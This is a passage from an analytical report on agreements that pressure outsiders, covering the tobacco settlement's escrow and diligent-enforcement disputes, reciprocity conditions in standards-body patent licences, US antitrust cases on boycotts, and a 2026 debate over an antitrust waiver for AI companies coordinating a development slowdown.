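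The rating agency Moody's estimated that the six losing states together lost about $500 million, or 50 to 60 percent of their payments for 2014. If all the states had shared the cut equally, each would have lost 17.8 percent of a year's payment. Indiana lost $63 million, according to WFYI (2013). Maine kept the $44 million it had already received for 2003 and expected about $5 million more (Maine Attorney General, *Maine prevails in nearly $50M case with Cigarette Manufacturers*, 2013).

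The panel had defined diligent enforcement as an "ongoing and intentional consideration" of the law's requirements, together with a significant attempt to meet them. Its criteria included the share of the money due that a state had collected, the number of lawsuits it had filed and the number of staff it had assigned. Indiana's attorney general objected that the panel had invented a standard and applied it to conduct from a decade earlier. The objection is largely right about the timing. By the time of the ruling, the states had finished their enforcement for every year from 2004 to 2012, so they could not have followed the definition in those years either.

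The ruling led to a further dispute about how to treat the states that had settled. *State v. Philip Morris Inc*, an opinion in Maryland's appeal, explains that these 22 had left the case before anyone decided whether they were diligent. The agreement did not provide for this. In the ten-state example, suppose four states settle early and the panel finds that two of the other six were not diligent. There are at least three ways to share out the $168 million:

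- If the four count as diligent, the two losers bear the whole cut and lose $84 million each.
- If the panel first removes the four states' 40 percent of the cut, the two losers share what is left and lose $50.4 million each.
- If the four count as laggards, six states share the cut and the two losers lose $28 million each.

The panel chose the second kind of reduction. Missouri argued that the agreement required the panel to determine every state's diligence before reallocating anything. According to *State of Missouri, Appellant/Cross-Respondent v. American Tobacco Co., et al*, a Missouri trial court ordered the auditor to treat 20 of the settling states as not diligent when calculating Missouri's loss, and the companies appealed. A brief by the State of Missouri (2016) shows that the parties were still arguing the point before the state's supreme court in August 2016. A Maryland appeals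 court ruled in October 2015 that a lower court had wrongly let the panel's reallocation stand (Lexis Legal News, 2015).

Any agreement that shifts one party's penalty onto the others will face this problem if some of them settle first. One sentence in the tobacco agreement on how to count parties that settle could have prevented years of appeals.

### The later rounds and the settlements that replaced them

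The arbitrators for 2004 declined to define diligence and assessed each state's efforts in its own circumstances. The panel for 2005 to 2007 took a similar view but listed nine things it would consider, including data checks, inspections and the effect on the market. It stressed that diligence did not require perfection. It also considered how states used their directories, although the companies had earlier promised not to hold the absence of directory laws against a state.

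That panel held a joint hearing in July 2022 and Maryland's own hearing in March 2023, about 16 to 18 years after the events. Maryland presented 11 witnesses and the companies presented two. The witnesses explained, among other things, how an official had copied wholesalers' quarterly totals into a spreadsheet in 2007 and compared them with tax returns.

According to the Maryland Attorney General's copy of the award, Maryland removed 14 outsiders from its directory in those three years, and the number listed fell from 19 to six. The state filed 12 lawsuits against outsiders that had not made their deposits and won 11 judgments, but it rarely collected any money. The directory appears to have been far more effective than the lawsuits. The companies pointed out that the state had not audited the sales reports, but the panel found the state's checks adequate, partly because the companies' own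 sales data closely matched the state's.

Most states avoided such hearings by settling. In September 2020 a group of them settled existing disputes over the 2018 and 2019 adjustments and anticipated disputes over those for 2020 to 2022, as recorded in the Nebraska Attorney General's *2018 through 2022 NPM Adjustments Settlement Agreement* (2020). The Nebraska Attorney General's *2023 and 2024 NPM Adjustments Settlement Agreement* covered the next two years, and by then Pennsylvania, Illinois and Iowa had joined the group.

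A state that settles before a year ends no longer risks its whole payment in a later dispute over that year. It may still have a reason to enforce, because the original settlement has rules on diligence. The California Attorney General's *NPM Adjustment Settlement Agreement* includes sections on a shared data clearinghouse and on arbitrating diligence.

The states that held out waited years for their money. When Iowa settled in 2023, it was one of nine states still in what its press release called "slow-moving and massive arbitration proceedings", according to Tobacco Law Blog. Some of the disputed sums were more than 18 years old. In August 2024 Massachusetts settled seven years of disputes for $600 million (Insurance Journal, 2024). The agreement, published by the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, scheduled some small companies' payments for 2005 to 2011 for 15 April 2026. Washington State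 obtained more than $277 million from R.J. Reynolds and other companies and then about $66 million from Philip Morris, according to The Seattle Medium's *Washington State To Receive $66 Million From Philip Morris In Tobacco Settlement*.

The clause led every state to pass the model law, and it was easy to check that they had. But lawyers argued for two decades over whether states had enforced the law diligently, because diligence was a matter of opinion and a state could lose up to a year's settlement income over it. The auditor has to deliver a preliminary calculation 40 days before each payment and a final one 15 days before, but the arbitration clause sets no deadline for deciding whether a state was diligent.

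A drafter could keep most of the incentive and avoid much of the litigation by replacing the diligence standard with a numerical one. For example, a state might be exempt if tax records showed that outsiders had made deposits on at least 90 percent of the cigarettes they sold there. That would be harsh on a state with many smugglers or uncooperative foreign suppliers, so the agreement might also need to offer another way to qualify, such as removing every defaulting brand from the directory within 60 days. An auditor could apply either test within months, while the state could still correct its mistakes.

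### Whether the states became the signatories' partners

Critics say the settlement made the states partners in protecting the big cigarette makers' sales, and several of its terms support this claim. A state's income falls when the signatories sell less, and can fall further if outsiders gain market share. The escrow laws had to neutralise the signatories' cost disadvantage "effectively and fully", and the signatories promised to support the model law in state legislatures. The Indianapolis Business Journal reported that the general counsel of Philip Morris's parent company said the 2003 ruling sent "a strong message" about enforcing the laws on outsiders. Outsiders also brought antitrust suits against the escrow laws.

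The states reply that cigarettes do harm no matter who makes them. According to the model law's findings, an outsider could use its cost advantage to make large profits quickly and have no assets left by the time smokers fell ill. The deposit ensures that there is money to claim, and a firm gets it back if no claim against it succeeds. The adjustment's stated purpose in the agreement is to protect public health. If smokers can switch to a brand that is 35 cents cheaper, some who might have quit will keep smoking.

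This is a good argument for making outsiders pay something, but it does not explain why a state's own income should depend on the signatories' market share. A state could have secured future claims by requiring deposits, without putting its settlement money at risk, and could have made smoking more expensive by raising its tax on every pack. The link to market share mainly benefits the signatories, who presumably would not have agreed to such large payments without some protection against being undercut.

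The charge describes what followed less well. The original companies' shipments fell from 409 billion cigarettes in 1999 to 110 billion in 2025, mostly because Americans smoked less. Their market share also fell, from 94 percent in 1999 to 76 percent in 2022, as outsiders and companies that joined later sold a larger share. If the states were the signatories' partners, they were not very effective, and many spent years fighting the companies over the money.

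## Patent licences that depend on the other side's conduct in standards bodies

Patent owners can put pressure on outsiders themselves, by refusing to license a firm that won't license them in return, whereas the tobacco companies relied on state governments. Several standards bodies allow such a refusal, but the owner still has to license everyone else.

### Why a standard needs promises from patent owners

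A technical standard is a specification that lets products from different makers work together, such as phones and mobile networks. Standards often include patented inventions. A patent is *essential* to a standard if nobody can comply with the standard without infringing the patent. Engineers can choose a different technique while they are still writing the standard. Once manufacturers have built products around the standard, the owner of an essential patent can demand far more than the invention was originally worth, or refuse a licence. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2026) gives the risk that such investment could be wasted as a reason for its patent policy.

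Standards bodies therefore ask owners for a promise in advance. An owner that promises *fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory* (FRAND) terms may charge a reasonable price for its patent, but must not favour some licensees over others. Standards bodies leave the price to negotiation, so disputes over what is reasonable can end up in court. An owner that promises a *royalty-free* licence charges nothing, though it may still ask for a signed agreement on matters such as which country's law applies.

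The signatories here are the patent owners that have made such a promise. Joining a standards body does not always make a firm a signatory.

### ETSI's clause 6.1

When ETSI learns of an essential patent, its director-general asks the owner to promise irrevocably in writing, within three months, to grant FRAND licences. Members and non-members get the same request, and either may refuse. A member that makes the promise must license non-members as well as members. Non-members have rights under ETSI's policy but no legal obligations.

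The owner can tick a box on the declaration form to make its promise "subject to the condition that those who seek licences agree to reciprocate". It can then refuse a licence to a non-member that will not license its own essential patents. The policy has no separate rule for suspending a licence already granted.

The clause does not define "reciprocate", so it is unclear whether a non-member must license only the patent owner it is dealing with or every firm that uses the standard. ETSI's *Intellectual Property Rights (IPRs)* states that ETSI takes no position on the correct interpretation of its policy, so courts have had to interpret the clause. In a dispute between the patent owner Optis and Apple, the court examined the words "those who seek licences" in a judgment published by BAILII, a database of British and Irish case law.

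### The form shared by ITU, ISO and IEC

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and two other international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, use the same patent form, the *Patent Statement and Licensing Declaration*. On it, a patent owner chooses between licensing free of charge, licensing on reasonable terms and refusing to do either. The first two options cover any number of applicants worldwide, including non-members. If the owner refuses, the standard may not include anything that depends on the patent.

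An owner that chooses either kind of licence can make it conditional on reciprocity. Under the form's definition, which is clearer than ETSI's, the owner has to license an applicant only if the applicant will license its own essential patents for the same standard, free or on reasonable terms.

This definition creates a problem for an owner that licenses free of charge, because an applicant can satisfy the condition by offering its own patents at a reasonable price. The applicant then pays nothing and still collects royalties. According to ITU's *Record of revisions to the Patent Policy, the Forms and the Guidelines*, ITU added an option to its form in July 2004 that lets an owner licensing free of charge reserve the right to charge any applicant that insists on charging.

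### The W3C Patent Policy

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for the web and aims to keep them royalty-free. Its patent promises bind firms that join a standard's working group, but not firms that are only members of the consortium. A participant must license its essential patents free of charge to anyone, whether or not they belong to W3C.

In return, the participant may require a royalty-free licence to all the essential patents that the other firm owns or controls. It may also require the other firm to offer that licence to everyone. A firm that refuses these terms does not get a licence from the participant.

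The participant may also suspend a licence if the licensee sues it for infringing a patent that is essential to any W3C standard, or to a draft at the patent-review stage. Under this *defensive suspension*, a firm that sues the licensor over one standard can lose its free licence to another.

### What two patents can obtain for one

Suppose a member of a standards body owns two patents essential to a standard for chargers, and a non-member owns one. The member sells 10 million chargers a year and the non-member sells 4 million. At a reasonable royalty of €1 per patent per charger, the non-member would owe the member €8 million a year, and the member would owe the non-member €10 million. But the non-member has not promised to charge a reasonable royalty, and if it can name its own price, it will ask for €3 per charger, or €30 million a year.

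| What the member promised | Condition attached | Non-member pays | Member pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRAND licence | None | €8 million | €30 million |
| FRAND licence | Reciprocity | €8 million | €10 million |
| Free licence | None | Nothing | €30 million |
| Free licence | Reciprocity as ITU defines it | Nothing | €10 million |
| Free licence | The same, plus the right to charge firms that charge | €8 million | €10 million |
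| Free licence | Royalty-free reciprocity, as at W3C | Nothing | Nothing |

Without the condition, the member would have to license both its patents even if the non-member overcharged for its own. The condition makes the non-member choose between charging a high royalty and selling chargers.

Suppose its chargers earn €40 million a year before royalties. If it accepts FRAND reciprocity, it ends up with €42 million (40, less 8, plus 10). If it refuses, it has to stop selling chargers and gets only the €30 million from the member, so it accepts. If its chargers earned less than €28 million, it would do better to refuse.

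This assumes that the member can get an injunction, a court order that stops the non-member's sales. Lawyers disagree about whether a patent owner that has made a FRAND promise can get one. Mossoff (2023), in *Patent Injunctions and the FRAND Commitment*, argues that it can and calls the many academics and officials who disagree "profoundly mistaken". A reciprocity condition should strengthen the member's case, because the member never promised a licence to a firm that refuses to reciprocate.

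A third firm that makes chargers but owns no patents has no licence to withhold from the non-member. It is protected only if firms with patents require the non-member to license its own patents to everyone in return, as W3C allows. Defensive suspension doesn't help it, because only a licensor that has itself been sued may suspend a licence.

### Rambus made no promise and needed no licence

Reciprocity has little effect on a firm that makes no products. Rambus, an American company, develops and licenses computer memory technology but does not make memory chips, according to a talk by Kenneth Glazer of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (2007). Rambus took part in JEDEC, which sets standards for memory chips, and left before JEDEC adopted one of its main standards in 1998. That standard included four inventions that Rambus had patented, according to Quimbee's *Rambus Inc. v. FTC*.

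JEDEC required its members to disclose patents and patent applications that affected its standards. Troutman's *In the Matter of Rambus, Inc* describes how members with patents in a standard had to agree to license them on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms before JEDEC approved it. Rambus had left JEDEC without making that promise for the 1998 standard. A reciprocity condition would have given the chip makers little leverage, because Rambus did not need their patents to make chips.

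In August 2006 the FTC, which enforces competition law, ruled that Rambus had deceived the standards body JEDEC by not disclosing its plans to patent key technology, and had gained an unlawful monopoly as a result. In February 2007 it ordered Rambus to license the technology and capped the royalties, according to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Reverses Federal Trade Commission in Important Standard Setting Case*.

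The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ruling on 22 April 2008 in *Rambus Inc. v. F.T.C*. The FTC had argued that, if Rambus had been open, JEDEC would either have chosen other technology or have demanded a promise of reasonable royalties. The court held that avoiding such a promise was not monopolisation, even if it led to higher royalties. According to Mondaq's *FTC's Rambus Decision Concerning Patent Holder's Behavior in Standard Setting Process*, the court reasoned that high prices that exclude no competitor do not limit competition and may attract more of it. The FTC had therefore failed to prove its case, even if Rambus had broken JEDEC's rules.

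Under the decision, a monopolist's deception can still be illegal if it harms competition. Kelley Drye's *The D.C. Circuit's Rambus Decision* pointed to a conflict with another appeals court's ruling in *Broadcom v. Qualcomm*. Even so, the drafter of a pact should not rely on competition law to hold a firm to a promise it never made.

### Leaving, selling and never joining

Standards bodies can make it harder for a firm to leave without obligations. A W3C participant has no duty to license its patents for a standard if it leaves within 90 days of the first public draft. If it leaves later, it must license any essential patents on what was in the drafts published by then, for the life of those patents. It can exclude particular patents during set periods, but it must identify them, which gives the engineers a chance to avoid them. Under these rules, a firm in Rambus's position would have had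 to license its essential patents on what the published drafts contained, unless it had openly excluded them, but not its patents on features added after it left.

An owner could also try to escape its promise by selling the patent. ETSI and ITU both treat the promise as binding on the buyer, and require the seller to write it into the sale contract in case a country's courts disagree. The carmakers had no such rule when Rover left ACEA, so its emissions were no longer counted with those of the other members.

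None of this binds a firm that never joined. ETSI can ask the firm for a licence, and then ask through members that have influence with it. If the firm refuses before the standard is published, ETSI looks for other technology and stops work if there is none. If the firm refuses after publication, ETSI's members can vote to redesign the standard. As a last resort, ETSI can ask the European Commission to consider steps such as withdrawing recognition of the standard.

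A standard is easy to redesign in the first months of work but very hard to redesign after several years. *Is There Room for Royalties in W3C Recommendations* describes a working group that has spent years on a standard when a non-member comes forward with a patent and demands royalties. Under the current policy, W3C can design around the patent, abandon the standard or, in exceptional cases, accept other licensing terms. If it accepts royalties for the outsider, the participants that promised free licences must still grant them. This protects users of the standard but rewards the firm that held out.

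### Releasing a duty to one firm only

An escape clause like the battery makers' gives a *general release*, because one outsider's untested model lets all five signatories use the short test for competing products. A reciprocity condition gives a *targeted release*, because a patent owner that refuses one firm a licence still owes licences to every other firm, and other owners' promises don't change.

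A pact is much less fragile if a rival's offence suspends only that rival's licence. When each of four rivals had a 10 percent chance a year of triggering the escape clause, the pact had only a 28 percent chance of lasting three years. At the same odds, one-year licence suspensions would leave an average of 3.6 of the four rivals licensed at any time, and the signatories' duties to one another would continue in full.

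A targeted release also places the burden on the firm that caused it. Signatories owe the duty to license to the outsider, so the outsider loses when a signatory withdraws the licence. The fire test, by contrast, mainly protects households that buy batteries, so relaxing it would put them at greater risk although they have done nothing wrong.

A signatory may invoke the condition to get rid of a competitor. In the charger example, the member might win many of the 4 million sales that the non-member would have to give up. The trigger therefore needs to be hard to invent. W3C's trigger for suspension, a lawsuit, is a good model because it leaves a dated public record that names the parties. A claim that a rival has not offered "reasonable" terms is much easier to make and takes far longer to settle. A drafter could require an independent ruling on such a claim before a signatory may refuse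 a licence.

### When signatories cannot withhold the benefit

The battery makers cannot use a targeted release for the fire test itself. Their testing restores trust in all home batteries, so they cannot stop the sixth firm from benefiting. They could reduce its gain by testing less, but that would also reduce their own gains and expose buyers to more fires.

They could withhold something else, such as access to the shared laboratory. Testing leaves each firm €22 million worse off, whatever the others do. If access to the laboratory is worth more than €22 million a year to each firm and only signatories can use it, all six will sign. If it is worth €5 million, the sixth firm will stay out. It will also stay out if it already has a good laboratory, much as Rambus did not need the chip makers' patents.

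If signatories refuse to license a patented cut-off switch to a battery maker that hasn't joined the agreement, its batteries will be more dangerous and its customers will suffer for its refusal to join. Withholding a discount on testing equipment would be safer.

If a label showed buyers which brands of battery had been tested, the outsider would gain less from the trust that the signatories' testing creates. To make joining worthwhile, the label would have to cut the outsider's €40 million gain by more than 55 percent, to below the €18 million it would get as a signatory. The pact would also need an entry threshold to get started, because testing would still not pay for a company that did it alone.

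## Putting pressure on outsiders within competition law

A patent owner that refuses an outsider a licence usually acts alone and withholds something it owns. If several signatories agree to cut an outsider off from its suppliers or customers, US competition law treats them much more harshly than it treats the patent owner. Signatories are far freer to ask a government to act against the outsider than to cut it off themselves.

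### What an outsider's signature is worth

In the battery example, joining the pact would cost the sixth firm €22 million a year. Each of the five signatories would gain another €8 million from its testing, or €40 million in total. They could pay the sixth firm's €22 million and still be €18 million better off. But if they persuaded the main supplier of battery cells to stop serving the sixth firm until it signed, they might gain the full €40 million without paying the firm anything.

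A conditional clause can give signatories a stronger motive to put pressure on an outsider. If the entry threshold were six firms, the other five would get nothing until the sixth signed and €18 million each afterwards, so its signature would be worth €90 million to them in total. A rule that ends the signatories' exemption from regulation when their market share drops below 80 percent has a similar effect. An escape clause or a payment adjustment reduces the motive somewhat, because it offsets part of what the signatories lose to the outsider.

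The signatories would also gain if the sixth firm never signed and went out of business, since they would pick up its customers. A court cannot easily tell whether they wanted to reduce fires or get rid of a competitor. Under US law, courts therefore look mainly at what the firms agreed to do and how it affects competition.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, meaning illegal regardless of their actual effects. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A firm acting alone can generally choose whom it deals with, unless it uses monopoly power to keep rivals out.

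### The dressmakers' boycott of shops that sold copies

In the 1930s American makers of fashionable dresses were losing sales to firms that copied their designs and usually charged less. Neither copyright nor patents protected the designs. The makers formed the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members refused to supply any shop that sold copies.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fashion Originators' Guild of America, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941) describes how the boycott worked. In 1936, the Guild's 176 member dressmakers sold more than 60 percent of women's garments with a wholesale price of $10.75 or more. Most shops had to stock some of their dresses. About 12,000 shops signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because the Guild threatened to cut off their supplies. The Guild sent its members white cards listing the cooperating shops and red cards listing the others.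 Allied textile makers sold cloth only to dressmakers that supplied cooperating shops.

The Guild also had many of the procedures that a well-drafted pact needs. It registered designs, sent "shoppers" to inspect stores, and ran trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. It audited its members' books and fined those that sold to shops on red cards. It fined one member $1,500 and warned that the next fine would be $5,000.

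The FTC ordered the Guild to stop, and the Supreme Court upheld the order. The Court objected that the plan limited where makers could sell and where shops could buy, and subjected everyone who refused to comply to an organised boycott. The Court rejected the defence that the Guild had not fixed prices or limited production. It described the Guild as "in reality an extra-governmental agency", with its own rules, courts and punishments.

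The Guild wanted to show that the boycott was reasonable and had benefited makers, workers, shops and customers. The FTC declined to hear much of this evidence, and the Court agreed that it did not matter, because the purpose of the combination was to destroy a competing type of business. Even if copying had been unlawful in every state, the dressmakers would not have been entitled to suppress it themselves. The battery makers could not count on the dangers of an untested battery to justify a similar boycott.

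The five signatories could still have a panel decide whether the outsider has launched an untested model, if the ruling affects only their own testing duties. The panel becomes much riskier if its ruling obliges shops to drop the outsider's batteries. The Court also criticised the Guild for making members reveal "the intimate details of their individual affairs". An independent inspector should therefore see each firm's records and tell the other firms only whether that firm complied.

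In *Allen Bradley* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court condemned another boycott, in which contractors, manufacturers and a union jointly shut outside makers of electrical equipment out of a market. The union's participation did not protect the businesses. But *A Primer On Antitrust Law Fundamentals*, which cites the Court's decision on the Guild, notes that courts increasingly apply the rule of reason to joint refusals to deal that have a plausible justification, instead of condemning them automatically.

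The Supreme Court took that approach in 1985 in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, a case about a buying cooperative for office-supply shops that had expelled a member. The Court declined to condemn the expulsion automatically without evidence that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its rivals needed to compete. For the battery makers' shared laboratory, much would therefore depend on whether an outsider could get its batteries tested elsewhere.

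### The coal wage agreement aimed at small mines

Signatories can also put pressure on outsiders through a third party that deals with both. In the American coal industry, that party was the United Mine Workers, a union that negotiated wages with large and small mining companies. Under a 1950 national agreement, companies also paid royalties into the union's welfare fund. The fund's trustees sued a small firm, Phillips Brothers Coal Company, for unpaid royalties, and the company brought its own claim against the union.

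According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), Phillips alleged that the union and the large companies had agreed to deal with overproduction by eliminating the small companies, and that the union would impose the 1950 terms on every company, whether or not it could afford them. Phillips also alleged that the union and the large companies had refused to lease coal land to non-union mines or buy their coal, and had cut prices to drive small firms out of the market. A jury found against the union.

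Much of unions' bargaining is exempt from the Sherman Act. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a union may agree wages with a group of employers and then, as its own policy, seek the same wages from everyone else. It loses the exemption if it promises the group that it will impose those wages on other employers. The Court reasoned that such a promise takes away the union's freedom to decide what to ask of each employer and gives the group a way to raise its rivals' costs. The Court later declined to abandon this distinction in *Ramsey v. Mine Workers*, which again involved the miners' union.

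The Court also ruled that an employer may not make its signature conditional on the union imposing a similar contract on the employer's competitors. This comes close to banning one kind of conditional clause. Under an ordinary entry threshold, a signatory's duty might begin when 80 percent of the industry has joined, but outsiders remain free to refuse. Under the clause in *Pennington*, the employer would sign if the union made its rivals accept the same terms. Losing the exemption did not automatically make the agreement illegal, but it made the union subject to the same law as any other business.

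The distinction also applies outside labour law, though less precisely. A cell supplier might sell only to battery makers that run the fire test for its own reasons, such as its insurance costs. But if it adopts that policy because the five signatories made it a condition of buying from the supplier, the policy starts to look like a boycott. Either way, the sixth firm can't buy the supplier's cells unless it runs the test, so a court would want to see emails and minutes showing why the supplier acted.

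On the same day that it decided the miners' case, the Court allowed an agreement between butchers' unions and food shops on the hours for selling meat. *Labor-Antitrust—Union Held to Forfeit Exemption from Sherman Anti-Trust Act*, a law review note, discusses the two decisions together. The butchers were bargaining over their own working day, whereas the miners' union had allegedly promised to change the terms at other companies.

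*Pennington* also protects efforts to win government support. The union and the large companies had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for firms that sold coal to the federal government. They had also urged the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, to cut back on purchases that the wage order did not cover. The Court held that jointly trying to influence officials does not violate competition law, even if the purpose is to eliminate competitors. Phillips could not recover damages for what the Secretary had done. The trial judge had told the jury otherwise, so the Court reversed the judgment and sent the case back.

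The five battery makers can therefore lobby together for a law requiring every firm to run the fire test, even if they openly hope it will hurt the sixth. The protection does not cover a sham, such as a series of baseless complaints meant only to delay a rival's permits. It also does not cover a private agreement to enforce the test while the five makers wait for the law.

### The suits over tobacco escrow laws

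The escrow laws combine a private agreement with state power by requiring cigarette makers outside the tobacco settlement to deposit money for each cigarette they sell. Outsiders and their importers argued that the laws made the states enforcers for a cartel.

In 2002 Freedom Holdings and another importer of cigarettes made by outsiders sued New York. They claimed that the settlement let the big companies raise prices without fear of being undercut, and that the state's escrow and contraband laws punished anyone who tried to undercut them. The trial court dismissed the case, but in January 2004 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, revived it. The court said that the importers' allegations, if true, described an output cartel of the kind that is illegal per se.

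New York relied on a doctrine that exempts states' own decisions from the Sherman Act. When a state lets private firms restrain competition, the doctrine protects them only if the state has a clear policy of allowing the restraint and actively supervises it. The court found that, on the facts alleged, New York enforced the deposits but did not supervise the prices that the cigarette makers charged.

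The importers then lost at trial in 2009, and the Second Circuit affirmed the judgment in October 2010. Competition law overrides a state law that requires or authorises firms to violate it, or that puts irresistible pressure on them to do so. New York's laws raised outsiders' costs, but each manufacturer still set its own prices and could compete for customers. Other federal appeals courts also rejected challenges to escrow laws.

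The cigarette makers had a separate defence, which succeeded in *A.D. Bedell Wholesale v. Philip Morris* (2001), where a wholesaler sued them over the settlement. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, thought the wholesaler had described an antitrust violation. It still dismissed the case because the companies had negotiated the settlement with state governments, which gave them the same protection as firms that lobby for a law.

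A drafter can take some comfort from these cases, though New York needed eight years to win. In the safest version, legislators choose the rule, officials enforce it and each firm sets its own price. If, without a statute, the five battery makers had agreed to charge every outsider a deposit, they would have been in much the same position as the dressmakers.

### Three ways for a state to penalise non-signatories

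An outsider will sign to avoid a state penalty only if the penalty is large enough and likely enough. Suppose a government threatens the sixth battery maker with a penalty of €50 million a year. Signing costs the firm €22 million, so it will sign if it puts the chance of having to pay the penalty above 44 percent. If it puts the chance at 30 percent, it expects to lose only €15 million by staying out, so it doesn't sign.

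England's Responsible Actors Scheme scores high on both. After the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people, inspectors found dangerous cladding and other fire defects in many blocks of flats. The government wrote a contract under which developers repair, at their own expense, the life-threatening fire defects in taller blocks they built or refurbished in the previous 30 years. Under 2023 regulations, an eligible developer that does not join the scheme and sign the contract may not carry out major developments or get building-control approval, so a housebuilder that refuses would have to close much of its business.

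By the government's deadline in March 2023, 39 developers had signed and 11 had not. Most of the 11 signed under threat of the regulations, before they took effect that July. Repairs went more slowly. A penalty for not signing does little to make signatories work faster, so in December 2024 the government had to agree a further plan with developers to speed up repairs.

Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 set a severe penalty, but publishers could reasonably doubt that they would ever face it. The section followed the Leveson inquiry into press misconduct, including phone hacking. A publisher outside a recognised regulator would normally have had to pay the other side's legal costs when sued over a story, even if it won. A publisher inside one would normally not have had to pay the other side's costs, even if it lost. The idea was that members offered cheap arbitration, so a publisher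 that refused to join had made the court case necessary.

Ministers never brought section 40 into force. Only one regulator, Impress, sought and gained recognition, and no major national newspaper joined it. Most belonged to IPSO, which refused to apply for recognition. Newspapers argued that the rule would punish them for true stories and that a state-backed system of recognition threatened press freedom, and they could campaign against it every day. In 2018 the government announced it would not use the provision, which removed whatever pressure remained, and Parliament repealed it in the Media Act 2024.

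Australia's packaging covenant, which began in 1999, was a voluntary agreement to reduce packaging waste. A national measure committed the states and territories to regulate larger brand owners that did not sign. Those firms would have to recover and recycle their packaging and report on it, so that they would gain no cost advantage over signatories. This design resembles the tobacco escrow laws, except that no state stood to lose income if it failed to enforce the rules.

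Enforcement was weak and uneven, and a review for the government in 2021 found that firms could still free ride. In 2023 environment ministers agreed that the national government should itself regulate packaging.

| Scheme | What a non-signatory faced | Who had to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Actors Scheme (England) | A ban on major building work | One national government | Nearly all the large developers signed, but repairs were slow |
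| Section 40 (England and Wales) | The other side's legal costs, even after winning | Ministers, to bring it into force | Never used, and no major national newspaper joined |
| Packaging covenant (Australia) | Recycling and reporting duties set by each state | Eight states and territories | Weak enforcement and continued free riding |

The English building scheme had advantages that a drafter may not be able to copy. Developers depend on planning permission, there were only about 50 of them, and few voters sympathised with firms that had built unsafe flats. The Australian design is milder and fairer, since it requires outsiders to do roughly what signatories do, but it needs an enforcer with a reason to act. Section 40 faced a further difficulty because newspapers objected to the regulator as well as to the cost. If an outsider rejects the pact on principle, a higher penalty may strengthen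 its opposition.

### The AI companies' request for an exemption

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to jointly slow the development of their most powerful systems. He recognised that the law might be an obstacle and wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported.

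It was less clear how much the companies wanted to do under such a waiver. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) described the request as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them carry out a coordinated slowdown. That is a much larger request, because it would let companies agree on a limit and enforce it as well as discuss one.

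The companies also disagreed on whether they needed a waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. His position is consistent with Amodei's if Lehane was referring to exchanging information and Amodei to limiting development.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded on 15 September, according to CNA's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He said he was giving his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. He objected to companies asking for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because regulation could keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, as quoted in a legal analysis on Mondaq.

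Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian rival, made a similar complaint. He argued that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. The large American developers do have commercial interests to protect. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that openly downloadable models, many of them Chinese and cheaper to run, were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told the site that many of the safety concerns were sincere but that the companies were commercially vulnerable.

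A company can have both motives at once, as the battery makers could, so its sincerity is a poor test of whether to grant an exemption. Better tests are whether a small developer could meet the rules and whether the exemption would let large developers exclude it.

The Justice Department, which shares enforcement with the FTC, was more open to discussion but did not offer an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who leads its antitrust work, suggested that existing law could allow coordination on safety, according to the Mondaq analysis. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that he said on 17 September that the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI threats. He also promised a meeting to any leading AI company that asked for one, and said none had yet. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the department's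 antitrust division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

Neither man said that companies could lawfully agree to slow down. "Existing law suffices" may mean that companies can already do what they want, or that they can do what officials think they should be allowed to do. The second reading seems more likely for a joint limit on pace.

The companies did have reason to complain of uncertainty. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had included some safe zones. They asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one when *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, covered the issue. In April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quoted Omeed Assefi, then the department's acting antitrust head, as open to "creative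 solutions" but determined to crack down on unlawful collaboration.

Most of the antitrust specialists surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another said major developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to keep their systems safe, and preferred regulation in advance. At least one was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination.

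By the end of November, Amodei was asking for legal limits, which he called the only way to ensure that every company complied. Under *Pennington*, the companies may campaign together for such a law. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies could absorb its fixed costs more easily than small ones. No new laws had passed as of 2 December, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

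### Why a joint slowdown may count as a limit on output

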